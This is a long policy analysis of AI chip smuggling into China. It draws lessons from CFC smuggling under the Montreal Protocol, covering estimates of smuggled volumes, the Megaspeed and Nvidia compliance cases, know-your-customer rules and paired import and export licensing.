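CNAS estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its researchers modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the second, a working cloud company acts as a front, buying in bulk from server makers and re-exporting part of the stock. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, a range of plausible values. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, running the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

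As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. If the median estimate is right, smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the range is 1 to 40 per cent.

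The newest estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. That figure is the median, and Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the true one is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Outside China, it added up alleged diversions of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted the doubtful ones, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling affects the estimate most. Before any discount, the total would be about 350,000 if investigators had detected 80 per cent of the trade, but 2.8 million if they had detected 10 per cent. Epoch AI allowed for that whole range and chose a median of 25 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Inside China, it multiplied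 the number of dealers, put at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both ranges are wide. Similar results from other researchers add less support than they seem to. Epoch AI based its dealer model on CNAS's work, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, which also published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, started from the CNAS figure to reach an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up almost nine-tenths of Epoch AI's list of allegations.

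### The Megaspeed gap

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to customers that include the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, Bloomberg's journalists found that it had imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. More than half were from the then-new Blackwell generation, Thairath adds. But when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Epoch AI.

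The missing 50,000 were not necessarily in China, since a company expanding this fast may have thousands of servers in storage or in transit. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in December Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, without giving a number. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

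Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia's inspectors used the same count, they could have accounted for every chip on their list and still missed 50,000.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections over six months by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had produced "no evidence" of illicit transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would make a full inventory of its chips and verify its compliance (Cheong, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, 2026). By then the US Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*,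 2026), and Malaysia was looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had sent its imports abroad (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). The indictment unsealed in December alleges diversion, but no court has tested that allegation yet.

Even a complete inventory shows only where chips were on the day it was taken. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that smugglers installed Blackwell chips in data centres abroad, waited until they had passed inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China for the AI developer DeepSeek. Nvidia had already sought later checks in 2024, when, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), it asked Dell and Super Micro to verify that South-East Asian customers still had their servers.

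### What could stand in for the atmosphere

Factory output and sales come closest to a global total. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has shipped by splitting its quarterly revenue among chip models and dividing each model's share by its price. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Factory records would be more exact, and Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

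To find the smuggled chips, officials would then have to subtract every chip whose location they knew. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Even if officials located 95 per cent of that power, the remaining 5 per cent would be larger than the amount smuggled. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which would help officials locate the 95 per cent. Smuggled chips are more likely to be in the rest, and may have left no financial or supply records.

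Electricity use reveals more about a single site than about a country. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 140,000 chips in CNAS's median estimate would need around 175 megawatts, less than 0.02 per cent of China's average electricity use. But an inspector can compare a data centre's electricity bill with its declared stock of chips. Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips, if they were all Blackwells, would have needed nearly 90 megawatts before cooling, and a landlord or power company would know whether anyone was using that much. A low bill would not prove smuggling, because the chips could be sitting unused in a warehouse.

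Satellite images can show a new data centre's size, cooling equipment and power supply, which suggests how many chips it could hold. They can't show whether the chips came from Nvidia or Huawei, or how they got there. Small purchases are even harder to spot. One Chinese dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which would fit in an ordinary server room.

Prices can at least show whether supply is tight. In Britain the price of most CFCs stayed flat or rose slowly after the ban, but R-502, a refrigerant that Russia did not make, quickly became more expensive. The Independent took the contrast as evidence of smuggling from Russia. The rise in Shenzhen's server prices in 2026 is harder to interpret, because Chinese demand was growing while enforcement tightened. Smugglers may have delivered fewer chips than the year before, or they may have delivered more while demand grew even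 faster.

Regular location checks would be the closest equivalent to the monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan because they would show where chips are, but they would count only the chips that responded.

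## Does it help that so few companies make the goods?

Few companies made CFCs, and even fewer make AI chips. Governments eventually paid many CFC producers to close. They can't do that with AI chipmakers, so they rely on the companies that sell the chips to choose their customers carefully. How carefully a company chooses depends on what it stands to lose and what the law requires it to check.

### From the factory to the smuggler

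In the mid-1980s five American companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market. A decade later Russia had seven producers of ozone-depleting substances, according to the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999). Including those in Western Europe, Japan, India, China and Latin America, there were probably a few dozen producers worldwide in the 1990s.

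New producers could start up quickly because CFCs are simple to make. The process dates from the 1930s and uses common industrial chemicals. That helps explain how Chinese output grew almost tenfold between 1986 and 1996.

Far fewer companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. The chips then reach customers through many more companies. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. The rest buy from resellers, who get their stock from a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics.

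Two cases dominate Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions. One centres on Super Micro, a server builder, and the other on Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's certified cloud providers. Neither is a small reseller, the kind of company over which Nvidia has the least control. Large cases are easier to notice, so their true share of smuggling is probably lower than the list suggests. But if even half of the smuggled chips pass through a few big buyers, inspectors would do better to start with those buyers than with hundreds of resellers.

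Buyers can also deceive the factory. CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei. Front companies had placed the orders. Huawei puts two dies in each of its 910C AI chips, so it could have made up to a million of them. A million 910Cs would have roughly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

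Better checks at a single company could have prevented that loss. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 makes it harder for chip factories to treat a design from an unapproved company as exempt from the controls, according to Morrison Foerster. McGuire (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, explains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the rule is meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. It would not affect the smuggling of Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes for a legitimate customer.

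### Paying factories to close

Russian factories made 118,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1990 but only 12,070 tonnes in 1998, according to the World Bank. *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*, a report by the environmental news site edie, states that they could still have made about 140,000 tonnes a year. They were using less than a tenth of their capacity, and a rise in the black-market price might have led them to use more. That is presumably why foreign donors paid them to close rather than to cut their output.

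Ten governments, including those of the United States, Germany and Japan, put up $19 million, and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, was to add $8.5 million. The World Bank planned to pay out 30 per cent once every producer had signed and the rest once independent inspectors had confirmed that every plant had closed permanently. A company that held out, hoping to take over its rivals' customers, would have blocked everyone's payment, including its own.

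Russia banned production from 20 December 2000. edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports that the World Bank paid the seven companies $17.3 million after confirming the closures, and said it would monitor the sites for five years. In 1998 the plants had half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons. The whole $27.5 million was about half the street value of the gas that one Florida shipping company had brought in.

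However, the closures came too late to explain the decline in smuggling from Russia. In 1990 the country made about 48,000 tonnes more ozone-depleting substances than it used, but by 1998 the surplus had fallen to just over 2,000 tonnes. China had already become the main source of contraband. The payments ensured that Russian production would not recover.

The illegal trade in China was still active when CFC plants there began to close. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had approved $150 million in 1999 to phase out Chinese CFC production, and a later agreement moved the final date forward to 2007. In 2005 a Ningbo company was still offering CFC-12 in false packaging, but it needed a factory to supply the gas. But others could build new plants after the old ones closed, as the illegal production of CFC-11 after 2012 showed.

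Closing plants would defeat the purpose of the chip controls, because it would deprive American buyers as well as Chinese ones. The closest thing to a production limit is the cap on shipments to China in the January 2026 Federal Register rule on the H200, and that cap rises whenever American sales do.

### Who loses when the goods are diverted

Western chemical companies had invested in substitutes for CFCs, so smuggling cost them sales. A cylinder of CFC-12 that a smuggler passed off as HFC-134a took the place of a cylinder of real HFC-134a. Even correctly labelled contraband hurt the companies, because it allowed drivers to put off converting their cars. Some smugglers also copied the companies' brands. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the cylinders that Malaysian customs seized in 2000 carried the name of a major US producer but came from China.

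The evidence that producers had a motive to help is stronger than the evidence that they did help in particular cases. European makers of HFCs later set up a confidential hotline for reporting smuggling, but the tip that exposed Taifun came from a customer.

Some producers even gained from smuggling. Most of the CFCs smuggled from Nepal into India came from European factories, which could still legally supply developing countries. The European companies earned the same whether or not the gas stayed in Nepal, while Indian producers lost sales to the smugglers. A supplier that compared its orders with the size of the Nepalese market might have become suspicious, but it had no commercial reason to make the comparison.

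Nvidia is in much the same position as those European companies, since it earns as much from a chip that someone later diverts as from any other. Legal penalties do little to change this. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. Suppose that a seller makes a gross profit of 75 per cent, about what Nvidia has reported in recent years. A $100 sale then earns $75 and risks a $200 fine, so the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of having to pay it is more than:

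75 ÷ 200 = 37.5 per cent

A company several sales away from the smuggler is far less likely to be held liable, because officials would have to show that it knew about the diversion or ignored signs of it.

Nvidia has more to fear from politicians. It needs licences from the US government to sell to China at all, and Congress may soon ban sales of its newer chips there. Scarcity also helps, because as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it loses little by turning away a suspicious buyer. If supply catches up with demand, it will lose more revenue by doing so.

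### What sellers have to ask

Export law makes sellers responsible for some basic checks. Under the "know your customer" guidance that BIS first issued in 1996, an exporter that sees no warning signs, or "red flags", may rely on what a customer says about who will use the goods and where. If it sees a red flag, it has to investigate. If it can't find a good explanation, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example by applying for a licence.

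The exporter may not protect itself by staying ignorant. BIS gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will end up. Such deliberate ignorance usually makes an enforcement case worse for the company. The law may also treat one employee's knowledge as the company's, so a salesperson's private doubts can make the firm liable.

The listed red flags include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer with little or no business background, and a freight company named as the final destination. The Tampa property firm that ordered AI chips looks very similar to the bakery example.

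BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds warning signs specific to AI chips. One is a customer that received no such chips before October 2022, when the controls began. BIS advises sellers to check whether the customer was founded after that date, who owns it, whether it plans to resell the chips and to whom, and whether its data centre has enough power and cooling to run them. BIS also suggests asking customers to promise to pass the export conditions on to later buyers. It recommends visits to data centres but does not require them.

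Many honest companies would raise some of these flags, because few businesses bought AI chips in bulk before 2022 and many AI cloud companies are new. A seller that investigated every new customer equally would waste most of its effort, so it has to judge which flags matter, and it earns money when it dismisses them.

BIS also advised sellers to look more closely at data centres with at least 10 megawatts of power for AI servers, enough for about 8,000 H100s, not counting cooling. A site needs only about one megawatt to run enough chips to reach the new licensing threshold for rentals to Chinese companies. Sellers that had saved their closest checks for the biggest sites now have to examine much smaller ones.

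A seller's responsibility lessens with each resale, because companies further up the chain are liable only if they knew of the planned diversion or ignored signs of it. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs an arrest, and usually an extradition, to put anyone on trial. If the first buyer has promised to pass on the export conditions, the seller may have a claim for breach of contract, but it still won't know where the servers are.

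Under the November rule, the government does part of the checking. Sales to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia now generally need a licence, so officials can examine the buyer before the chips leave, even if the seller suspects nothing. The new limit on renting still depends on what the seller knows. But according to Morrison Foerster, it also covers a later owner who starts serving Chinese customers on a large scale, even if that owner had no part in the original export.

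### Megaspeed and Nvidia's defence

Nvidia's critics accuse it of taking its customers' word too readily and playing down smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026, after the Super Micro charges, two senators, one from each party, asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). One of them, Elizabeth Warren, later contrasted his statement with recent criminal cases, including Operation Gatekeeper and Super Micro, in a letter described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026).

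Megaspeed is the hardest case for Nvidia to explain. BIS tightened its rules on Chinese-owned companies in October 2023. According to McGuire, who draws partly on reporting by the New York Times, ownership of Megaspeed passed three weeks later from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a new company in Singapore. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported chips worth about 800 times that sum.

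New cloud companies often begin with borrowed money and one big customer, and Megaspeed soon had billions of dollars in financing and a commitment from Alibaba. Renting chips to a Chinese company was legal then. But BIS had listed a customer's lack of business background as a red flag since the 1990s, and the timing of the ownership change gave Nvidia another reason to ask who really controlled the company.

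Huang answered before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so. He told the senators that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had checked shipments to Megaspeed, where servers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months, until it got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

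Huang's defence depends on what Nvidia believed, but the law also covers red flags that a company failed to explain. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company. If they had warned it about Megaspeed, Nvidia would find it much harder to plead ignorance. Huang also admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about an affair with Alice Huang, though he denied giving her confidential information. Whether or not the affair affected sales, a relationship like that could make compliance staff reluctant to challenge a customer.

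Megaspeed reportedly went on the no-sale list in June 2025 but kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire thinks one of those customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Sellers can supply Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

Server builders depend on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could require them, as a condition of supply, to stop selling to any company on its no-sale list. A customer could still hide behind a new name, but a company that Nvidia had refused would find it harder to get the chips from a server builder.

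Huang said that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. He also cited Fleet Intelligence, the location tool, but argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling". McGuire agrees that the government has to do more, but he calls the affair a "massive compliance failure" and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. Tim Scott, the Senate committee's chairman, asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

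### Will the controls create new producers?

Regulators wanted the CFC ban to create a market for substitutes. The US government worries that chip controls will also create one, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead and help it catch up. Huang told the senators that the United States is best served when the world's AI systems run on American technology.

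Huawei's production seems to be growing quickly, though the estimates differ and are over a year old. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A 910C has about three-quarters of the raw computing speed of an H200, so 600,000 of them would match about 450,000 H200s. That is roughly half the number of American chips BIS had approved for China by the end of May 2026.

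Selling more American chips might not slow Huawei much, since Beijing has held back H200s that the US was willing to export. Judging by prices in Shenzhen, some buyers still find Chinese chips a poor substitute for a B300. But smuggling probably weakens Huawei's position too, because developers who can get Nvidia chips have less reason to rewrite their software for another company's. Stricter enforcement would therefore give Huawei more customers while reducing China's total computing power.

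How fast Huawei can take advantage of this depends on its access to manufacturing equipment. The most advanced chipmaking machines that China can still buy come from ASML, a Dutch company, and use ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. The MATCH Act, one of the bills that McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would ban their sale to China. Chinese companies could expand CFC production tenfold in a decade because the technology was old and the equipment easy to get. Expanding AI chip production that much would be far harder for them without ASML's machines.

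## Would matching export and import licences work for chips?

Matching export and import licences would expose some chip smuggling, mainly cases where the buyer is invented or the chips never arrive. It would do much less to stop a real buyer from reselling chips after delivery. The United States now licenses the export of AI chips to most of the countries that smugglers use, but the importing country usually has no part in the decision. The ozone treaty requires licences for both exports and imports, and its record suggests that these achieve little unless someone compares them.

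### Two licences for one shipment

In 1997, after investigators had exposed the black market in CFCs, the parties to the Montreal Protocol added Article 4B, which requires each party to license both imports and exports (Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1997). The deadline was 1 January 2000 or three months after the article took effect for that party, whichever was later. Developing countries that were not ready could wait until 2002 for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and until 2005 for HCFCs, but they got no extra time for CFCs. A 2016 amendment extended the requirement to HFCs.

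The licences cover used, recycled and reclaimed gas as well as new gas, so labelling new CFCs as recycled no longer exempted them. Under a companion article, countries that were still making a substance for their own use after their deadline could no longer export used stocks of it, except for destruction.

Suppose an Indian company sells 16 tonnes of HCFC-22, about one container, to a dealer in Jordan. India's ozone office licenses the export and Jordan's licenses the import. Customs officers in Jordan check the import licence when the container arrives. If the exporter diverts the gas on the way, Indian records will show 16 tonnes leaving for Jordan, while Jordan will have an unused licence or none. Officials might see nothing wrong in either country's records alone, but they can tell that a container is missing by comparing the two.

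Article 4B does not tell countries to compare export and import licences, and it does not require a licence for each shipment. If India lets the company export 200 tonnes over a year under one licence, there is no separate permit for the container.

Countries do send yearly totals to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN staff, but these aren't due until 30 September of the following year. A container that disappears in January may therefore go unnoticed for 20 months. Often nobody can spot the gap even then, because countries don't have to say where their imports came from. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025), between 79 and 87 parties have left out this information each year since 2019. They accounted for 18 to 37.5 per cent of imports by weight.

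### Asking before the goods leave

Officials can also compare the two sides before a shipment sets off. UNEP's ozone branch runs an online system for this called iPIC, short for informal prior informed consent, which replaced a paper version in 2006. UNEP OzonAction's *The Informal Prior-Informed Consent* counts 112 member countries plus the European Union. A query works roughly as follows:

1. A company applies for an export licence and names the buyer, the substance and the quantity.
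2. The exporting country's ozone officer looks up the buyer on the platform, where countries share details of the companies allowed to trade.
3. The officer asks a counterpart in the importing country whether the shipment is acceptable.
4. The counterpart checks that the buyer has a licence and enough quota left, and that any permits are genuine.
5. If the answer is no, the exporting country can refuse the licence. UNEP's regional staff chase up missing answers.

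If the Jordanian dealer had a quota of 40 tonnes and had already imported 30, the officer in Jordan would object to the 16 tonnes, and India could stop the shipment before it left. But the system is voluntary, so India could still let it go.

Small importing countries have used iPIC to stop unwanted shipments. Kjupeva Nedelkova reports in *The importance of prior informed consent to prevent illegal trade* that North Macedonia prevented a shipment of carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting solvent, from the European Union in 2017 and one of HCFC-22 in non-refillable cylinders from China in 2019. Since the goods never arrived, North Macedonia did not have to seize, store or destroy them.

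Officials made about 100 queries a year before 2020, but about 5,800 in 2023 and 2024 together, covering 250,000 tonnes. They recorded 1,895 tonnes as rejected because the buyer had used up its quota or had no licence, the company names did not match, or the permits were false. UNEP OzonAction never learned the outcome for another 106,000 tonnes, or 42 per cent of the total. Recorded rejections over about ten years total more than 7,000 tonnes. In a 2018 award round for enforcement officers, participants reported stopping 47 illegal shipments totalling over 2,000 tonnes.

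These figures show that officers use the system and that it sometimes stops a shipment, but they are a poor measure of how much smuggling it prevents. The rejections in 2023 and 2024 were 0.8 per cent of the tonnage checked, or 1.3 per cent of the tonnage with a known outcome. These shares may be low because little of the trade was illegal, but smugglers may also have had convincing papers or never applied for a licence.

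Some rejections probably resulted from honest mistakes, such as a misspelt company name. A rejected exporter also still has the gas and can try another route, and officers competing for an award have a reason to count generously. Coverage is also thin for the newer gases. Officials checked 15,100 tonnes of HFCs in 2023, when developing countries alone reported consuming about 645,000 tonnes, though much of that never crossed a border.

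### Why the licences often don't match

When Brack and colleagues reviewed licensing in 20 countries in 2006, they found that the systems varied widely and that hardly anyone had assessed whether they worked. The next year the parties drew up a list of eight possible improvements, including iPIC, a permit for each shipment and cross-checks of trade data. All eight were optional. In 2025 the Ozone Secretariat reviewed 100 national systems, with results that the Environmental Investigation Agency summarises:

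| Feature | Systems out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reporting is mandatory | 79 |
| Exports explicitly require a licence | 70 |
| Each shipment needs its own licence | 29 |
| The system is fully electronic and tied to customs clearance | 25 |
| Goods in transit are covered | about 25 |

Some of the other 30 countries may license exports without saying so, although Article 4B has required it for two decades. The figure of 29 matters most for matching. For two of these countries picked at random, the chance that both license each individual shipment is only about 8 per cent. The share of actual trade licensed this way at both ends may be higher, because some large traders have stricter systems. The European Union, for example, requires licences for nearly all customs procedures and links its rules to detailed customs codes, according to a presentation published by the Ozone Secretariat.

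A party only has to report that it has set up a national licensing system, and nobody independently checks whether the system works. The Environmental Investigation Agency wants governments to make prior consent compulsory and to link all the licensing systems through a central database. Kjupeva Nedelkova also argues for compulsory consent, which would prevent the exporting country from issuing a licence until the importing country had agreed in writing. The Basel Convention already applies a similar rule to hazardous waste.

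The parties considered much weaker measures when they met in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) contains two proposals:

- African states asked for standard procedures for detecting illegal trade and handling seizures, a checklist for licensing systems, and studies of tracking tools and open-source licensing software. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), they thought the evidence collected since 2002 called for more concrete action.
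- Australia, Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland wanted countries to check companies' reports against customs data, automatically where possible, and to say where their imports came from. Their draft would also have encouraged licensing of re-exports and identified countries that were late with their annual data.

Neither draft mentioned prior consent, and both mostly used words such as "request" and "encourage". The parties still could not agree, even on optional extra tools, and will return to the subject in 2027, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that they had already put off a decision the year before.

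The Secretariat's account of the Kigali meeting does not name the objectors, but the preparatory talks in July suggest what the disagreement was about. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) reports that China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Colombia and several others agreed that licensing was important but wanted any new measures to be voluntary, because further duties would burden developing countries. India said that publishing the names of countries that had not complied could seem punitive, and many others joined it in asking for money and technical help instead. Argentina did not want to change a system that it said had worked for years. Some of these countries may have dropped their objections by November, so they did not necessarily block the decision.

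### What a second government could add

A scheme for chips could start with far fewer parties than the ozone treaty's 198. Washington could negotiate with one government at a time, beginning with Malaysia and Singapore, which appear in many of the smuggling cases, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which plans to import very large numbers of chips. Unlike the UAE and the United States, Malaysia and Singapore belong to iPIC, so they already have officials who answer this kind of question about refrigerants.

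Governments have paired export and import documents before. During the Cold War, Western governments issued import certificates, which recorded a buyer's promise to import the goods and not send them elsewhere without permission. After delivery, the buyer's government could certify that the goods had arrived. The United States later stopped requiring these certificates for most goods. But in 2017, BIS began requiring exporters of many sensitive goods to Hong Kong to first obtain a copy of the Hong Kong import licence. This rule lost most of its purpose in 2020, when the United States stopped treating Hong Kong separately from mainland China.

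None of the three countries seems to require a special permit to import AI chips, although each has done something about diversion:

- Malaysia announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. The government therefore has a legal basis for checking chips on the way out, but it does not approve buyers before the chips arrive.
- Singapore requires permits to export strategic goods, but its government said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. That year it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up.
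- The UAE promised in May 2025, alongside an agreement on AI with the United States, to bring its security rules closer to American ones and prevent diversion.

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders 100 B300 servers. BIS can study its application and its website, but Malaysian officials can more easily find out whether it pays staff, who signed its lease and whether the electricity company has agreed to supply the 1.4 megawatts the servers need. They could also visit the site without arranging it through another government.

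A Malaysian import permit would also give Malaysia its own grounds to prosecute. Malaysian officials could demand records that US investigators may be unable to get, and could punish a company for lying on its application without having to enforce American law.

Paired permits would also give the two governments figures to compare. If they had routinely compared such figures for Megaspeed, they might have found the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count before journalists did.

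However, a Malaysian trade official would lack one reason that an ozone officer has for refusing a doubtful shipment. Under the treaty's formula, each imported tonne of CFCs counts towards the importing country's limit. Malaysia has no limit on servers, and every shipment may bring investment. If the servers later go to China, that mainly harms American policy.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped how much computing power many countries could import, so each diverted chip would have used up part of a country's allowance. BIS could still issue licences faster to countries whose checks proved reliable, and more slowly when chips went missing. Without such an incentive, import officials might approve every application.

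### What consent would cost

Delays cost much more for chips than for refrigerants, because a cylinder of gas is just as useful a month later. If a B300 server costs $550,000 and loses all its value evenly over five years, each month of delay costs about $9,000 per server, or about $9 million for an order of 1,000.

But consent would not always add to the wait. Officials could start their checks when the buyer places the order, while the factory is still building the servers or the data centre is unfinished. If many buyers leave servers in their boxes for weeks, as Megaspeed reportedly did, a short check would mainly delay companies that had a building ready and customers waiting.

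The number of decisions also looks manageable if companies buy in bulk. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips in almost three years, or about 17,000 servers with eight chips each. If each consent had covered 100 servers, it would have needed about 170 consents. Small buyers would create more work per chip, but exempting them would encourage smugglers to split their orders.

A formal scheme would need a rule for unanswered requests. Treating silence as refusal could let an understaffed office hold up lawful trade for months, while treating it as consent would encourage smugglers to use the country with the slowest office. One compromise would be to require an answer only for new buyers and unusually large orders. Permits would also need some flexibility on dates. Ozone officials asked for this in discussions summarised by the Ozone Secretariat, because shipments run late and paperwork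 piles up at the end of the year.

China's controls on the H200 have left hundreds of thousands of the chips waiting in Hong Kong, an extreme example of how a second approval can hold up trade. Beijing is pursuing its own industrial policy, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly a cooperative government would decide. But any country that gains the right to refuse chips can use it for purposes that Washington doesn't share.

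A request for consent would also show a foreign government how much computing power a company planned to install, and where, perhaps months before its competitors knew. In the UAE, the national security adviser has also chaired G42, the country's leading AI company, so a rival might hesitate to submit its plans to the government. A list of upcoming deliveries would be valuable to thieves too.

American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, although the Commerce Secretary can release information in the national interest. BIS could limit the request to the buyer, site, chip model and quantity, leaving out prices and customers, and the importing country could still do most of its checks. Buyers who objected even to this could be asked to agree to disclosure as a condition of their licence.

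### Which frauds the second licence would expose

The table shows how a system of paired licences would fare against the frauds in both trades if both governments licensed each shipment, compared their records and answered honestly.

| Fraud | Known or alleged example | Would paired licences expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer does not exist | Invented customers in Thailand | Probably, when local officials look for the company |
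| The goods never reach the declared country | CFCs supposedly re-exported from Florida | Yes, once the governments compare arrivals |
| Both sets of papers name the wrong product | CFC-12 declared as HCFC-22 | No, unless the shipment exceeds a quota or someone tests it |
| The papers name a product that needs no licence | AI chips declared as computer parts | No, because there are no licences to compare |
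| The buyer hides its Chinese parent | A front company in Singapore | Only if local officials can find the real owner |
| A real buyer resells the chips | Super Micro's alleged South-East Asian customer | No, because the import was genuine |
| A Chinese company rents the chips | A data centre serving customers in China | No, because the chips stay where they are |

Paired licences work best against forged end-user statements. In the alleged Thai scheme, an American exporter or official had to judge from a distance whether a document was genuine. If they had asked the Thai government directly, the quality of the forgery would not have mattered. The conspirators could have registered real companies in Thailand instead, but they would then have needed premises and staff convincing enough to pass a site visit.

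In the two largest alleged cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, a real company took delivery of real servers, so the import and export licences would have matched. A second approval might even have made the buyer look more trustworthy.

Malaysia's permit rule for exports covers the later step, when the buyer sends the chips on. Someone who repacks servers in unmarked boxes is unlikely to apply for a permit, though. The rule becomes more useful in combination with an import permit, because officials can then work out how many chips a company should still have:

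chips that should be there = chips imported − chips lawfully exported

This resembles the Montreal Protocol's formula for consumption, applied to one company. If the company has imported 2,000 chips and has permits showing that it exported 300, it should be able to show an inspector the other 1,700, apart from any it has sold locally or scrapped. The inspector can't confirm from the licences that the company still has those chips, but can use them to work out how many to look for, then test that number with a location check or a random recall.

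## Could transit controls and customs cooperation stop rerouting?

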